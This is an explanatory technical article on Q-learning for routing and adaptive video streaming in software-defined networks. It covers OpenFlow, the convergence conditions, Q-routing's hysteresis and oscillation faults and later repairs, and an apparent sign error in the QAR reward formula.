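# Q-learning for routing and adaptive video streaming in software-defined networks, and how it fails

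## Software-defined networks, adaptive streaming and Q-learning

A software-defined network (SDN) is a computer network whose switches forward traffic by rules that a separate program, the controller, writes for them. The controller collects measurements from the switches, chooses paths for the traffic and installs the rules that put those paths into effect. Q-learning is a method of learning by trial and error that keeps an estimate of how well each available choice works in each situation and corrects the estimate after every try. The controller already collects measurements and can act on them, so a Q-learning routine can easily replace the part that chooses the paths.

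Researchers used Q-learning for routing before SDNs existed. In Q-routing, introduced in 1994, each node of a network learned for itself where to send packets. Researchers revived the idea for SDNs and extended it to video. Latah and Toker's 2018 survey, *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Software Defined Networking*, already described Q-learning as widely used in SDNs for routing and adaptive video streaming.

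### Switches, rules and the controller

A switch is a device with many ports that takes in each packet on one port and sends it out on another. In a conventional network the switches and routers also work out among themselves where packets should go, by exchanging messages with their neighbours. Network engineers call the moving of packets the data plane and the choice of where they go the control plane. An SDN leaves the data plane in the switches and moves the control plane into the controller, which is ordinary software on a server. (In a large network several servers may share the job, but they act as one controller.)

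The switches and the controller usually communicate through the OpenFlow protocol. McKeown, Anderson and colleagues proposed it in *OpenFlow* (2008) so that researchers could try new routing methods on campus networks in everyday use. Operators were reluctant to allow experiments with production traffic, and equipment makers kept the insides of their switches closed. But most modern switches already had a table for firewalls and traffic statistics, and OpenFlow gave an outside program a standard way to fill it in.

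Each row of the table is a flow rule. In the Open Networking Foundation's *OpenFlow Switch v1.5.1* (2014), the protocol's specification, a rule has match fields, which select packets by properties such as their addresses or the port they came in on; a priority, which determines which rule applies when several match; and instructions, usually to send the packet out of a certain port. It also has counters, which the switch updates for every matching packet, and timeouts, after which the switch removes the rule. The packets that match a rule make up a flow. A flow can be as narrow as one connection or as broad as everything that enters by one port. In most of what follows, it is one stream of data between two machines, such as a video session.

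When a server starts sending video to a viewer across three switches, the first switch compares the first packet's header with its rules and finds none for this flow. The table-miss rule, which matches every packet and has the lowest priority, 0, then applies. This rule is commonly set to send the packet to the controller. A switch with no table-miss rule drops the packet by default. The controller reads the packet's addresses, chooses a path and sends each of the three switches a rule specifying the port by which packets from this server to this viewer should leave. It then returns the first packet to the switch, which forwards it. The switches match later packets in their own tables and forward them at full link speed without the controller. After the viewer closes the video, the rules expire once no packet has matched them for a set time.

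A controller can also install rules before any packet arrives, so the first packet doesn't have to wait for the controller. That wait is longer when the path takes long to compute. McKeown and colleagues cited early results from Ethane, a forerunner of OpenFlow, whose controller could process over 10,000 new flows per second on a cheap desktop PC. They added that the rate would depend on how much processing each new flow needs.

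A learning controller observes the network through the counters and acts by setting the rules. The usual baseline is shortest-path routing, which sends traffic along the path with the lowest total of fixed link weights, regardless of current load. If two heavy flows have the same shortest path, it puts both on that path, even when a slightly longer one is idle.

### Adaptive streaming

Adaptive bitrate streaming over HTTP, the protocol used for web pages, is now the dominant way to deliver internet video (*DQ-Ladder*, 2026). The provider encodes the whole video several times at different bitrates and cuts every version at the same points into segments of one to ten seconds, so a player can switch quality from one segment to the next. A manifest file lists what is available, and the player requests the segments one by one, choosing a bitrate for each. The network delivers the segments but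 does not choose their bitrates.

The player keeps a buffer of segments downloaded but not yet shown. Each second of playback removes one second of video from the buffer, and each finished download adds a segment's length. Van der Hooft, Petrangeli and colleagues used a test video in two-second segments at seven bitrates from 300 to 2,436 kilobits per second in *A Learning-Based Algorithm for Improved Bandwidth-Awareness of Adaptive Streaming Clients*. On a connection that delivers 1,200 kilobits per second, a segment at the top bitrate takes about 4.1 seconds to arrive. If the buffer holds three seconds of video when the download starts, the picture freezes for about one second, which is called a stall. A segment at 866 kilobits per second arrives in 1.4 seconds, and the buffer grows. Stalls are harder to avoid in live television because viewers want little delay, so the player can hold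 only a small buffer.

Players choose a bitrate by timing their recent downloads, watching the buffer level, or both. Timing works well when a player has the link to itself but badly when several players share it, as when people in one house watch different films.

Akhshabi, Anantakrishnan and colleagues (2012), in *What Happens When HTTP Adaptive Streaming Players Compete for Bandwidth?*, traced the problems of players sharing a link to idle time. Once its buffer is full, a player waits between segment downloads and measures no bandwidth while it waits. When two players share a link of capacity C, each one's fair share is C/2, but each measures C if their downloads never overlap. Both may then switch to a bitrate that the link cannot carry for two players. Their downloads grow longer and overlap, both measure less and step down, and the cycle repeats. If one player's short download falls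 entirely within the other's longer one, the player with the longer download measures more than C/2 and can settle at a higher bitrate, which is stable but unfair. Even when the downloads coincide exactly and both measurements are right, the players can waste capacity. On a 4 Mbps link with available bitrates of only 1 and 2.5 Mbps, two cautious players both choose 1 Mbps and leave half the link unused, although one of them could have had 2.5 Mbps.

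The same authors then ran two copies of Microsoft's Smooth Streaming player on a link of 1.6 megabits per second. The players fell out of sync, stepped up to 0.845 megabits per second, above the fair share of 0.8, and fell back about 25 seconds later. About 12% of successive requests changed the bitrate. The link was 94% full and the two players differed little, so the problem was the switching, which viewers see as a picture that sharpens and blurs.

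Players can also underestimate the available bandwidth. *Picking a Video Streaming Rate is Hard* (2012) found that three commercial services chose video rates well on a quiet home network but badly alongside competing traffic. In a typical example, the video ran at one seventh of its fair share. The underestimation came from interactions between the buffer, HTTP and the congestion control of TCP (the protocol that paces most internet downloads). Bandwidth is still shared unevenly with newer players and newer congestion control. In *End-to-End Performance of Video Streaming With MPEG-DASH Over Satellite 5G IAB Networks* (2026), playing time was similar across users, but throughput and bitrate were much less equal under every congestion-control scheme compared.

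A controller could help here. Neither player can observe the other, but the controller reads the load on their shared link and can move one flow to another path or divide the capacity between them.

### Markov decision processes and the Q-learning update

Q-learning applies to problems with a certain form, the Markov decision process. It has four parts:

- a set of states S, the situations in which the learner may find itself;
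- a set of actions A;
- transition probabilities P, which give the chance of each next state after a given action in a given state;
- a reward function R, which gives the number the learner receives.

In a routing problem, the state might be the load on each link, the action a path for the next flow, and the reward the negative of the delay. The main assumption, called the Markov property, is that the next state and the expected reward depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history.

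The learner tries to maximise the total of its future rewards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total discounted reward to expect from taking that action now and the best actions afterwards. A learner with the correct Q-values needs only to choose the action with the highest value in each state.

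Nobody hands the learner those values, or the probabilities P from which to compute them. Q-learning starts from arbitrary values, usually in a table with one row per state and one column per action, and corrects one entry after each step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\bigr)$$

Here s is the state the learner was in, a the action it took, r the reward it received and s′ the state it reached. The max term is the highest Q-value in the row for s′, taken over the actions a′ available there. The bracketed expression is the target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, based on the current table. The learning rate α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves toward the target.

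Suppose the table holds −40 for sending a flow over a certain path. The controller sends the flow that way and receives a reward of −20. The best entry for the next state is −30, the learning rate is 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9. The target is −20 + 0.9 × (−30) = −47, and the new value is 0.5 × (−40) + 0.5 × (−47) = −43.5. The path turned out worse than its entry, so the entry moved halfway to the target. The same experience again would move it to −45.25. But the −30 is also an estimate, which other updates will change in the meantime, so the target moves too.

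### Exploration

A learner that always takes the action with the highest estimated value might never correct a wrong estimate. If the first flow on a good path meets a burst of traffic, the learner records a low value for that path in its table, avoids the path, and so never corrects the entry. The learner therefore has to sometimes take actions with lower estimated values.

The simplest rule is epsilon-greedy. With probability 1 − ε the learner takes the action with the highest Q-value, and with probability ε it picks any action at random. Its weakness is that it tries all the lower-valued actions equally often. Suppose three paths have Q-values of −30, −32 and −60. With ε = 0.1, the learner picks each of the two lower-valued paths 3.3% of the time, even though the path at −32 may well be the best and the path at −60 almost certainly is not.

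Softmax exploration weights the choice by the values:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

The parameter β, the inverse temperature, is a positive number that sets how strongly differences in Q-value affect the choice of path. At β = 0.05 the three paths get about 47%, 43% and 10% of the choices. At β = 0.5 they get 73%, 27% and almost none. The right β depends on the size of the rewards. Switching from milliseconds to seconds divides every Q-value by a thousand, so the same β would then give the paths nearly equal shares.

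Starting values also affect which actions a Q-learner tries first. Van der Hooft and colleagues, who put a Q-learner inside a video player, set all the starting values to zero and subtracted a constant from the rewards so that every reward was negative. Untried actions then had higher values than any the learner had tried, so it chose them early.

### What the convergence proof requires

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the entries of the table converge to the correct Q-values with probability 1, under certain conditions. The environment must be a Markov decision process with a finite number of states and actions and with fixed probabilities. The rewards must be bounded. The learner must try every action in every state infinitely often. And the learning rates must shrink at a suitable pace: if α₁, α₂, α₃ and so on are the rates at successive tries of one action in one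 state, then

$$\sum_i \alpha_i = \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i^2 < \infty.$$

The first sum ensures that the updates can correct any error in the starting value. The second makes the later steps small enough for chance variation to average out. Rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on satisfy both; the series starts at 1/2 because the theorem requires every rate to be below 1. A constant rate of 0.5 fails the second.

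The idea behind the proof also explains its conditions. Suppose each experience (state, action, reward, next state) is written on a card, and the cards are stacked in order with the newest on top. To take action a in state s, a player searches down from the top for a card showing that pair, then tosses a biased coin whose chance of heads is that card's learning rate. On heads, the player collects the reward, moves to the next state and continues with the cards below. On tails, the player discards the card and keeps searching. A player who reaches the bottom receives the Q-table's starting value for the pair. Watkins and Dayan showed that the current Q-table entries are exactly the best achievable scores in this game. They also showed that, as the deck grows, the game's probabilities and average rewards approach those of the real process, so the scores approach the correct Q-values. This requires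 every state-action pair to keep appearing in the deck and all the cards to come from the same unchanging environment.

In a live network, the probabilities that Q-learning assumes are fixed often change. Demand varies over the day, links fail and operators add capacity, so the recorded experience mixes samples from what are in effect several different networks. Video players can react to a controller without violating the assumptions of a Markov decision process, as long as their reactions follow the same probabilities each time. A software update to the players changes those probabilities, and so does a second learner on the same link, because its behavior changes as it learns. In the experiments of *BRAVR* (2026) on virtual-reality video over Wi-Fi, two users' bitrate decisions affected each other's adaptation through the shared channel.

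Another weakness is that the state leaves out the players' buffers. A controller's counters record how many bytes crossed each link, usually as of some seconds ago, but not how many seconds of video each player has buffered. Link loads can be identical when players have full buffers and are about to go idle, and when they are close to a stall. The Q-table treats both cases as one state, even though the same action leads to different outcomes. *EchoWM* (2026), on putting the carriers of mobile base stations to sleep, addresses this with a model that predicts how players' responses to each command change the traffic that follows. A plain Q-table has no such model, so its designer can only add more fields to the state.

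Adding fields to the state adds entries to the Q-table, and the learner has to try them all. The Q-learner of van der Hooft and colleagues had 56 states and four actions, or 224 entries, and they trained it on 3,000 simulated viewings of a ten-minute video, about 500 hours of playback. A controller that sorts the load on each of ten links into low, medium and high already has 59,049 states, and with five paths to choose from it has nearly 300,000 entries. Some of those states, such as the ones that follow a rare failure, may come up only once a year. On a live network, each try of an inferior path also delays somebody's packets, and operators were already reluctant to allow such experiments. Watkins and Dayan conceded that having to keep trying every entry is a strong condition, but under their theorem's assumptions no method could guarantee the best policy with less.

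The theorem's condition on learning rates makes it hard for the table to track changes in the network. With a rate of 1/i, the thousandth try of a path moves its entry by a thousandth of the gap. If a link on that path has just lost half of its capacity, the table will take a very long time to reflect it. With a constant rate of 0.5, the old value has almost no weight after ten tries, so the table adapts quickly, but its entries never settle and jump with every burst of traffic. An engineer who expects the network to change will probably prefer the constant rate, even though the theorem then no longer guarantees convergence.

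Even when all its conditions hold, the convergence result guarantees correct values only in the limit of infinitely many tries. It puts no bound on how long learning takes or how poor the service may be in the meantime. It also applies only when the values are stored in a table. Watkins had shown in his 1989 thesis that Q-learning may not converge correctly when the values are stored in other ways, including the neural networks that later designers used when the tables grew too large.

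## Q-routing: packet routing learned at each node

Routing by measured delay is older than Q-learning. The ARPANET, the research network that grew into the internet, had no controller. Each node (the packet switch at a site) chose its own routes, and from 1969 those choices depended on how long packets had to wait. *The Revised ARPANET Routing Metric* (Khanna and Zinky, 1989) describes the version that went into service in May 1979. Each node timed the packets it sent over each of its lines, averaged the times over ten seconds, and broadcast the average to all the other nodes if it had changed enough. Each node then computed the quickest path to every destination from the same list of delays.

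### Oscillation in the ARPANET

The scheme used the delay of the last ten seconds to predict the delay of the next ten. This worked in light traffic, because packets hardly queued and the rest of the delay was fixed. In heavy traffic the broadcast itself changed the delay. Khanna and Zinky give the example of a network with two regions joined by two identical lines, A and B. Most of the traffic is on A, so A has a long queue and its node broadcasts a high delay. All the nodes recompute their paths, and nearly all the traffic moves to B. After the next measurement B has the long queue, and the traffic moves back. At any moment half of the capacity between the regions is idle.

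Khanna and Zinky found three causes. First, the cost of a line could vary too widely. A busy 56-kilobit-per-second line could appear 20 times as costly as an idle one, enough to drive all its traffic away. Second, nothing limited how much the cost could change from one broadcast to the next. Third, all the nodes changed their routes at the same time.

The July 1987 revision addressed the first two causes and left the path computation unchanged. The cost of a full 56-kilobit line was now at most three times that of an idle one, so traffic would take at most two extra hops (line crossings) to avoid it. The cost stayed flat until the line was half full, and a single update could change it by little more than half a hop. A line returning to service started at its highest cost, so traffic came back to it gradually. Khanna and Zinky modelled a line that would be 75% full if routing ignored load.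 Under the old metric, its cost would rise to four hops and it would lose over 90% of its traffic, compared with two hops and under 30% under the new one.

Between May and August 1987, peak-hour traffic on the ARPANET rose by 13%, while the average round trip fell from 635 to 339 milliseconds. Part of that drop came from a change in which nodes exchanged traffic, since the shortest possible paths were also 18% shorter in August. Khanna and Zinky credited most of it to the new routing metric. Packets no longer always took the quickest path, but they argued that under heavy load, routing should give the average route a good path instead of trying to give every route the best one.

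### The Q-routing update

Q-routing dispenses with both the broadcasts and the map of the network. In the 1994 algorithm of Boyan and Littman, in *Packet Routing in Dynamically Changing Networks*, each node x keeps a table with one entry for every pair of destination d and neighbour y. The entry Qₓ(d, y) is the time x expects a packet for d to take if it goes by way of y, including the wait in x's own queue. The node sends each packet to the neighbour with the lowest entry. That neighbour immediately returns one number, its own lowest entry for d, and x corrects its table:

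$$Q_x(d,y) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_x(d,y) + \alpha\,\bigl(q + s + \min_z Q_y(d,z)\bigr)$$

Here q is the time the packet spent in x's queue, s is the time it took to cross to y, and z runs over y's neighbours. This is the Q-learning update without a discount factor and with times in place of rewards, so it takes a minimum instead of a maximum. The state is only the packet's current node and destination, so queue lengths affect the table only through the measured times. Boyan and Littman also tried a neural network that took queue length and time of day as inputs, but the results were inconclusive.

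In an example with a learning rate of 0.5, node x's entry for reaching destination d through neighbor y is 20 time units. A packet waits 6 units in x's queue and takes 1 unit to cross to y, whose own best entry for d is 21. The new sample is 6 + 1 + 21 = 28, so x's entry moves halfway, to 24. If the next packet finds an empty queue, the sample is 0 + 1 + 21 = 22 and the entry drops to 23.

Node x can learn from a packet before it reaches its destination. But x learns of a queue five hops away only after each node in between has updated its own entry, which takes several packets. Boyan and Littman described the method as a form of the Bellman-Ford algorithm, in which nodes find shortest paths by repeatedly comparing their neighbours' distance estimates. The ARPANET's first routing scheme was another form, in which neighbours exchanged whole tables every two-thirds of a second. A Q-routing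 node instead updates one entry each time it forwards a packet.

### What the simulations found

*A Distributed Reinforcement Learning Scheme for Network Routing* (Littman and Boyan, 1993), an earlier report on the same work, describes the simulator in detail. Packets appear at random nodes with random destinations and wait in queues of unlimited length. Each node forwards one packet per time unit. The network holds at most about 1,000 packets at a time.

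Boyan and Littman tested three networks: a 7-hypercube (128 nodes with seven neighbours each), a 116-node telephone network and an irregular 6×6 grid. In all three, Q-routing sustained a higher load than shortest-path routing. They gave detailed results only for the grid, where they ran 19 trials at each load and reported the median of the trials' average delivery times after learning had settled. At very low load the two methods were nearly equal. As load rose, the shortest paths became congested while Q-routing kept delivering packets, until a further large increase overloaded it too.

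The gap comes from the grid's shape. The grid has 1,260 source-destination pairs, and the shortest paths for about 570 of them ran through each of two central nodes. Under high load, Q-routing learned to send part of that traffic on a longer route across the top of the grid.

Boyan and Littman also changed the network while it ran. When they cut links, Q-routing soon found other routes, though they reported this only qualitatively. When they switched all traffic from up-and-down to left-and-right, Q-routing performed poorly for a short time and then adapted.

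But shortest-path routing that ignores load is a weak baseline, since ARPANET engineers had been routing around queues for two decades. Andrag (2003), in *Reinforcement Learning for Routing in Communication Networks*, added a stronger one, a Bellman-Ford scheme that used average queue length as the cost of a link and sent the same amount of routing information as Q-routing. He compared the three on a simulated 30-node British telephone network, averaging 25 runs. Plain shortest-path routing was best at loads of 1.2 and 2.2 packets per time step. At 3.2, shortest-path queues overflowed and Q-routing had the lowest delivery time. Q-routing also settled about three times as fast as Bellman-Ford and stayed steady over 40,000 steps, while Bellman-Ford kept falling into temporary loops. But while Q-routing was learning, its delivery times were the worst of the three at low load and peaked higher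 than Bellman-Ford's at high load, and users of a live network would have experienced those delays.

Q-routing can also form loops. Tao, Baxter and Weaver (posted in 2025 but written much earlier) pointed out in *A Multi-Agent, Policy-Gradient approach to Network Routing* that it can suffer from the "count-to-infinity" problem. Suppose node A has the only short link to d, and its neighbour B reaches d through A in 2 units. When A's link fails, B's table still shows 2, so A sends its packets to B, and B sends them back. Each exchange raises the two estimates a little. If the next-best route takes 30 units, the packets bounce between A and B until the estimates pass 30.

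### Estimates that are never corrected

For their third change to the running grid, Boyan and Littman varied the load. Q-routing quickly found routes around the new bottlenecks when the load rose, but it adapted much more slowly when the load fell again, and its routes never returned to the shortest paths.

This happens because a node updates only the entry for the neighbour it has just used. For example, a node with a learning rate of 0.5 might be able to reach destination d in 6 time units through neighbour a or in 10 through neighbour b. During a rush, one packet through a takes 30 units.

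| Moment | True time via a | Entry for a | True time via b | Entry for b | Node sends via |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rush | 6 | 6 | 10 | 10 | a |
| Rush, after one slow packet | 30 | 18 | 10 | 10 | b |
| Rush over, one packet later | 6 | 18 | 10 | 10 | b |
| Rush over, 1,000 packets later | 6 | 18 | 10 | 10 | b |

Every packet now takes 10 units when it could take 6. Packets for other destinations may still go through a, but they update other entries. The node will return to a only if b's entry rises above 18, so even a moderate jam on b would not change the routes. The node updates an entry only when it sends a packet along that path, so it detects a slowdown on the path in use with the next packet but does not detect that an unused path has become fast again.

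Choi and Yeung, in *Predictive Q-Routing*, called this the hysteresis problem. The same fault makes Q-routing slightly worse than shortest-path routing even at a constant low load, because a node may never correct an early overestimate of the best route's delivery time. Optimistic starting values help at first by making untried neighbours look fast, but Andrag noted that they suit only an unchanging environment. Entries do not return to those values after a surge in traffic.

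### Exploration that causes congestion

The textbook remedy is to send some packets at random, which would also meet the convergence theorem's requirement that the learner keep trying every action. Boyan and Littman argued against this because a network keeps changing, so the exploration could never stop, and, more seriously, because a packet sent the wrong way joins a queue and delays every packet behind it.

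The harm from exploratory packets depends on the load. In the simple queueing model that Khanna and Zinky used, the average time to get through a link is 1/(1 − u) times the time to transmit one packet, where u is the fraction of the link's capacity in use. If exploratory packets raise u from 0.50 to 0.55, the average rises from 2 to about 2.2 transmission times. If they raise u from 0.90 to 0.95, it doubles from 10 to 20. Exploration that adds little delay at night could therefore congest a link at the busiest hour.

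Random exploration also distorts what the nodes learn. Each node observes only its own queue and its neighbours' estimates, so it cannot separate delay caused by ordinary demand from delay caused by other nodes' exploration. It might record a delay of 20 for a line that would take 10 if every node stopped exploring, and may move its own traffic as a result. Boyan and Littman wrote that the extra congestion "actually changes the problem the learners are trying to solve", but they did not simulate random exploration to measure the effect.

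### Full echo

Their alternative, "full echo", gathers information without risking packets. A node polls all its neighbours before every decision, and each returns its current estimate of the time to the destination. The node then updates its entries for all of them. In the example above, it would learn that a was fast again before it sent the next packet. In the simulation, the queries travelled on a separate channel and added nothing to the queues, but a real network would have to carry them. *Reinforcing Reachable Routes* pointed out that even basic Q-routing's overhead grows with the number of data packets. Full echo multiplies that overhead by the number of neighbours.

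At low load, full echo was indistinguishable from shortest-path routing. At high load, it beat shortest-path routing but did worse than basic Q-routing. The grid has two main crossings, one in the centre and one along the top, and full echo kept moving most of the cross-traffic from one to the other. When nodes quickly learn of a short queue, they all send their packets there, the queue grows, and they learn of that just as quickly. The ARPANET had the same problem, but full echo produced it without any broadcasts.

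Basic Q-routing avoided this problem because its estimates were out of date. A node that had stopped routing through the centre kept its old, high estimate of the delay there and continued to avoid it, so traffic remained divided between the crossings. These stale estimates kept routes stable during a rush but caused delays afterwards. Boyan and Littman knew of no single algorithm that was best at all loads.

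Better estimates alone would probably not have solved this, because each node chooses the quickest route for its own packets. Tao and colleagues showed the limits of that rule in two small cases. In the first, two packets leave a node at every step. One link takes 1 unit but carries a single packet and drops any other, and the second takes 6 units and carries everything. With a penalty of 21 for each lost packet, always using the fast link costs 22 per step and always using the slow one costs 12. Q-routing can do only one or the other at a given moment. Choosing the fast link at random a quarter of the time brings the average cost down to 10.75. (One packet on each link would cost only 7, but that takes coordination between the two choices.)

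In the second case, six packets cross a network with two routes, three on each, and each packet has a delay of 83. Adding a shortcut between the routes creates a third path. Each packet that switches to it shortens its own delay at first, so packets keep switching until two are on each path. Every packet then has a delay of 92, even though all the estimates are correct and the old arrangement is still available. This is Braess's paradox, first described for road traffic.

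Tao and colleagues proposed giving every router the same reward, the negative of all packets' trip times, and having each router adjust its probabilities of using each link. In simulations with only a handful of nodes, the routers learned to cooperate. But the method requires sending every router information about every delivery, and it reaches only a local optimum.

### Later repairs

Choi and Yeung designed predictive Q-routing to address the hysteresis. With each entry, the node stores the best time ever recorded for that path, the time of its last update and an estimated recovery rate, which is how fast the delay on the path falls when the node isn't using it. The node lowers the entries of unused paths at their recovery rates, but never below the best recorded time, and then picks the path with the lowest entry.

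Choi and Yeung set the learning rate to 1, so in the earlier example the entry for a would go to 30. With a recovery rate of 0.2 units per time step, it would fall below 10 after a little over 100 steps, and the node would send one packet to check the path. If the path is faster than the stored value, the recovery rate increases. If it is slower, the recovery rate falls by a tenth and the next check comes later.

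In simulations on the same six-by-six grid and several other networks, this method did better than Q-routing at low and changing loads and roughly matched it at high load. On a 15-node network, it returned to the shortest path after the load dropped, while Q-routing stayed on its detour. The checks caused slight oscillations, and each check sends a real packet that may arrive late.

Dual reinforcement Q-routing learns more from each packet. In Andrag's account, a packet from s that moves from x to y also carries x's estimate of the time back to s. Node y uses it to correct its own entry for reaching s through x, so each hop updates two entries without an exploratory packet. On Andrag's 30-node network, dual reinforcement Q-routing learned good routes much faster than Q-routing at loads of 2, 3 and 4. It can even refresh an entry that y is not using, if packets from s happen to arrive through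 x. But a path that no packets use in either direction gets no updates, so the fault in the table above can persist.

*Confidence Based Q-Routing* (Kumar and Miikkulainen, 1998) gives each Q-table entry a confidence value that decays while the entry goes without an update. The learning rate is high when the old entry has low confidence or the neighbour's estimate has high confidence. Andrag's version multiplied the confidence by 0.99 at each step, so an entry not updated for 100 steps had a confidence of about 0.37 at most, and the next sample moved it at least 63% of the way to the new estimate. Kumar and Miikkulainen reported faster learning at low and medium loads, better routes at high load and quicker adaptation to changes in network topology. *Confidence Based Dual Reinforcement Q-Routing* (1999) combined the confidence values with dual reinforcement, and learned better routes faster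 than either shortest-path or Bellman-Ford routing.

Confidence values speed up the correction of a stale entry once a packet takes that path, but they do not make a packet take it. A further variant does this by replacing each entry with a random draw from a bell curve around it, wider for entries of low confidence, and picking the lowest draw, so a long-neglected path is eventually chosen. Andrag described this as a cure for hysteresis, and it learned faster at low and medium loads with no penalty afterwards. But he ran it only at three constant loads, and hysteresis appears when load falls, so his simulations did not test whether the variant cures it.

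*Fully-echoed Q-routing with Simulated Annealing Inference for Flying Adhoc Networks* (2021) described a variant of full echo that uses one learning rate for the neighbour that receives the packet and another for the neighbours that were only polled. This reduced the oscillation at high load. Like the revised ARPANET metric, the variant limits how strongly routes respond to new information.

These repairs all keep one decision per packet, which modern equipment rules out. Boltres, Freymuth and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Near-Real-Time Telemetry-Aware Routing with Neural Routing Algorithms*, noted that a router may have only a few nanoseconds for each packet. In their method, a neural network instead sets link weights, from which the routers compute paths and rewrite their forwarding tables every few milliseconds. Their simulations included the time measurements take to cross the network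 and the time the neural network takes to respond, which earlier work had mostly ignored. Under those delays the earlier neural methods failed, while theirs still beat shortest-path routing. It worked best when every router gathered its own view of the network and made its own decisions. A central program has to wait for measurements from the far side of the network and for its decisions to travel back.

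## QAR: next hops chosen by a weighted reward

In Q-routing, each node learned from its own queue and its neighbours' estimates. An SDN controller can gather measurements from all the switches and do the learning in one place. Lin, Akyildiz and colleagues proposed such a method, QoS-aware adaptive routing (QAR), in *QoS-aware Adaptive Routing in Multi-layer Hierarchical Software Defined Networks* (2016). QoS, or quality of service, means measured performance such as delay, packet loss and throughput. QAR's reward weights each of these, so an operator can route a file transfer and a video call by different criteria.

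### Three levels of controllers

A single controller can become a bottleneck, and if it fails, the whole network loses its control plane. QAR spreads the work over three levels of controllers. Slave controllers read the switches' state and pass messages on, but cannot change the rules. Each domain controller writes the rules for one group of switches, called a subnet. One super controller oversees the domain controllers.

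If a new flow's destination is in the same subnet as its source, the domain controller chooses the path alone. Otherwise the super controller first chooses which subnets the flow will cross, and the domain controllers of those subnets then search for their parts of the path in parallel. This shortens the wait for the first packet, but combining the best sequence of subnets with the best path inside each one does not always give the best path overall.

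The same learning routine runs at both levels. Within a subnet, the state is the switch holding the packet and the action is the next hop. The learner picks hops by softmax, with a temperature τ (the inverse of β in the earlier formula) that falls linearly to nearly zero over T steps. It therefore tries all hops almost equally at first and takes the one with the highest Q-value almost every time at the end. Lin and colleagues define T as the time learning takes to converge, which an operator would have to know in advance.

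### SARSA and Q-learning

QAR does not use the Q-learning update. It uses a close relative called SARSA, after the five things that go into each update: state, action, reward, next state and next action. The two differ only in the last term of the target:

$$\text{Q-learning:}\quad Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\bigr]$$

$$\text{SARSA:}\quad Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\bigr]$$

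In SARSA, a′ is the action the learner actually takes next, even if only to explore. SARSA therefore estimates what a choice is worth given how the learner behaves, while Q-learning assumes every later choice is the best one.

Suppose a packet at node A must reach D through either B or E. The hop to B has a reward of −1. Two links lead from B to D, a good one with a reward of −1 and an overloaded one with a reward of −21. The hop to E has a reward of −2, and E's only link to D has a reward of −1. Future rewards are not discounted, and exploration makes the learner take the overloaded link on one in ten visits to B.

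| First hop | Q-learning's value | SARSA's value, on average | Average reward while exploring | Reward once exploration stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | −2 | −4 | −4 | −2 |
| E | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

Q-learning favours B and SARSA favours E, which is the better choice for packets until exploration stops. If exploration fades gradually and the learner still tries B now and then, SARSA's value for B rises to −2 and the two methods agree.

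SARSA's value is also noisier. With a learning rate of 0.9, one trip over the overloaded link can move the entry for B from −2 to −20. The learner then avoids B and rarely updates its entry, so the entry stays wrong, as stale entries do in Q-routing.

SARSA's caution is useful only if exploratory hops carry real traffic, and it is not clear that they do in QAR. *Intelligent Routing Algorithm over SDN* (Wumian, Saha and colleagues, 2024) describes QAR as moving a packet one hop at a time, with two messages between controller and switches for each hop. But Lin and colleagues' own account reads more like a search inside the controller, which uses the latest measurements and installs the path at the end. If so, exploration uses only computing time and the flow never takes an exploratory hop. The last column of the table then applies, and Q-learning would give the better answer.

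Q-learning also did better than SARSA in a small test on running traffic. Sossalla (2019), in *Investigation of Reinforcement Learning Strategies for Routing in Software-Defined Networks*, ran both methods 30 times on an emulated network of four switches and three flows, where the learner rerouted the streams as they ran. Both took about the same number of steps to settle, and Q-learning then had the lower average latency, by a few milliseconds at most. Each flow had only two possible paths, so there were few serious mistakes for SARSA to avoid.

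### What the reward formula rewards

For each hop from switch i to switch j, QAR computes

$$R = -g + \beta_1(\theta_1\,\text{delay} + \theta_2\,\text{queue}) + \beta_2\,\text{loss} + \beta_3(\phi_1 B_1 + \phi_2 B_2)$$

The β, θ and φ are weights between 0 and 1 that the operator sets for each kind of flow (these β have nothing to do with softmax). The other terms are:

- g, a fixed cost for forwarding the packet;
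- delay = (2/π) arctan(d − d̄), where d is the link's delay and d̄ the average over switch i's links;
- queue, the same formula for queueing delay, with the average over the whole subnet;
- loss = 1 − 2 × the fraction of packets lost;
- B₁ = 2 × (available bandwidth ÷ total bandwidth) − 1;
- B₂ = (2/π) arctan(0.01 × (available bandwidth − the subnet average)).

Every term except g lies between −1 and 1. Lin and colleagues write that a value near 1 marks a link the learner should prefer and a value near −1 is a penalty. The loss and bandwidth terms fit that description, but the delay and queue terms rise with delay and are added to the reward, so the formula as printed rewards slow links and long queues.

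For example, if a switch has two links with delays of 5 and 15 milliseconds, the average is 10, and the delay term is −0.87 for the fast link and +0.87 for the slow one. With a weight of 1, this term adds 1.75 more to the slow link's reward than to the fast link's, as much as B₁ would change between an empty link and one that is 87% full. The queue term would do more damage on a live network, because a growing queue would raise the link's reward and draw in more flows, which would lengthen the queue.

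The most likely explanation is that a minus sign was left out in print, and the simulations may well have used the correct version. *An Intelligent SDWN Routing Algorithm Based on Network Situational Awareness* (2023), on software-defined wireless networks, uses a simpler formula that adds spare bandwidth and subtracts delay, packet errors, distance and loss, so a missing minus sign would be easy to spot.

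Changing the sign would leave other problems. The arctangent flattens quickly, so the penalty would be 0.87 for a link 5 milliseconds slower than average and only 0.99 for one 50 milliseconds slower. Ignoring the discount, the learner would prefer a path with one average link and one link 50 milliseconds slower (total penalty 0.99) to a path with two links that are each 5 milliseconds slower (1.75), even though the second path is 40 milliseconds faster. The penalty also depends on the unit. If the program recorded delay in seconds, the penalty for the 5-millisecond gap would be 0.003 instead of 0.87, and the delay weight would have almost no effect.

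The delay term compares a link only with the other links of the same switch. A switch whose links all take 40 milliseconds scores the same as one whose links all take 5, so the total reward along a path is a poor measure of the path's delay.

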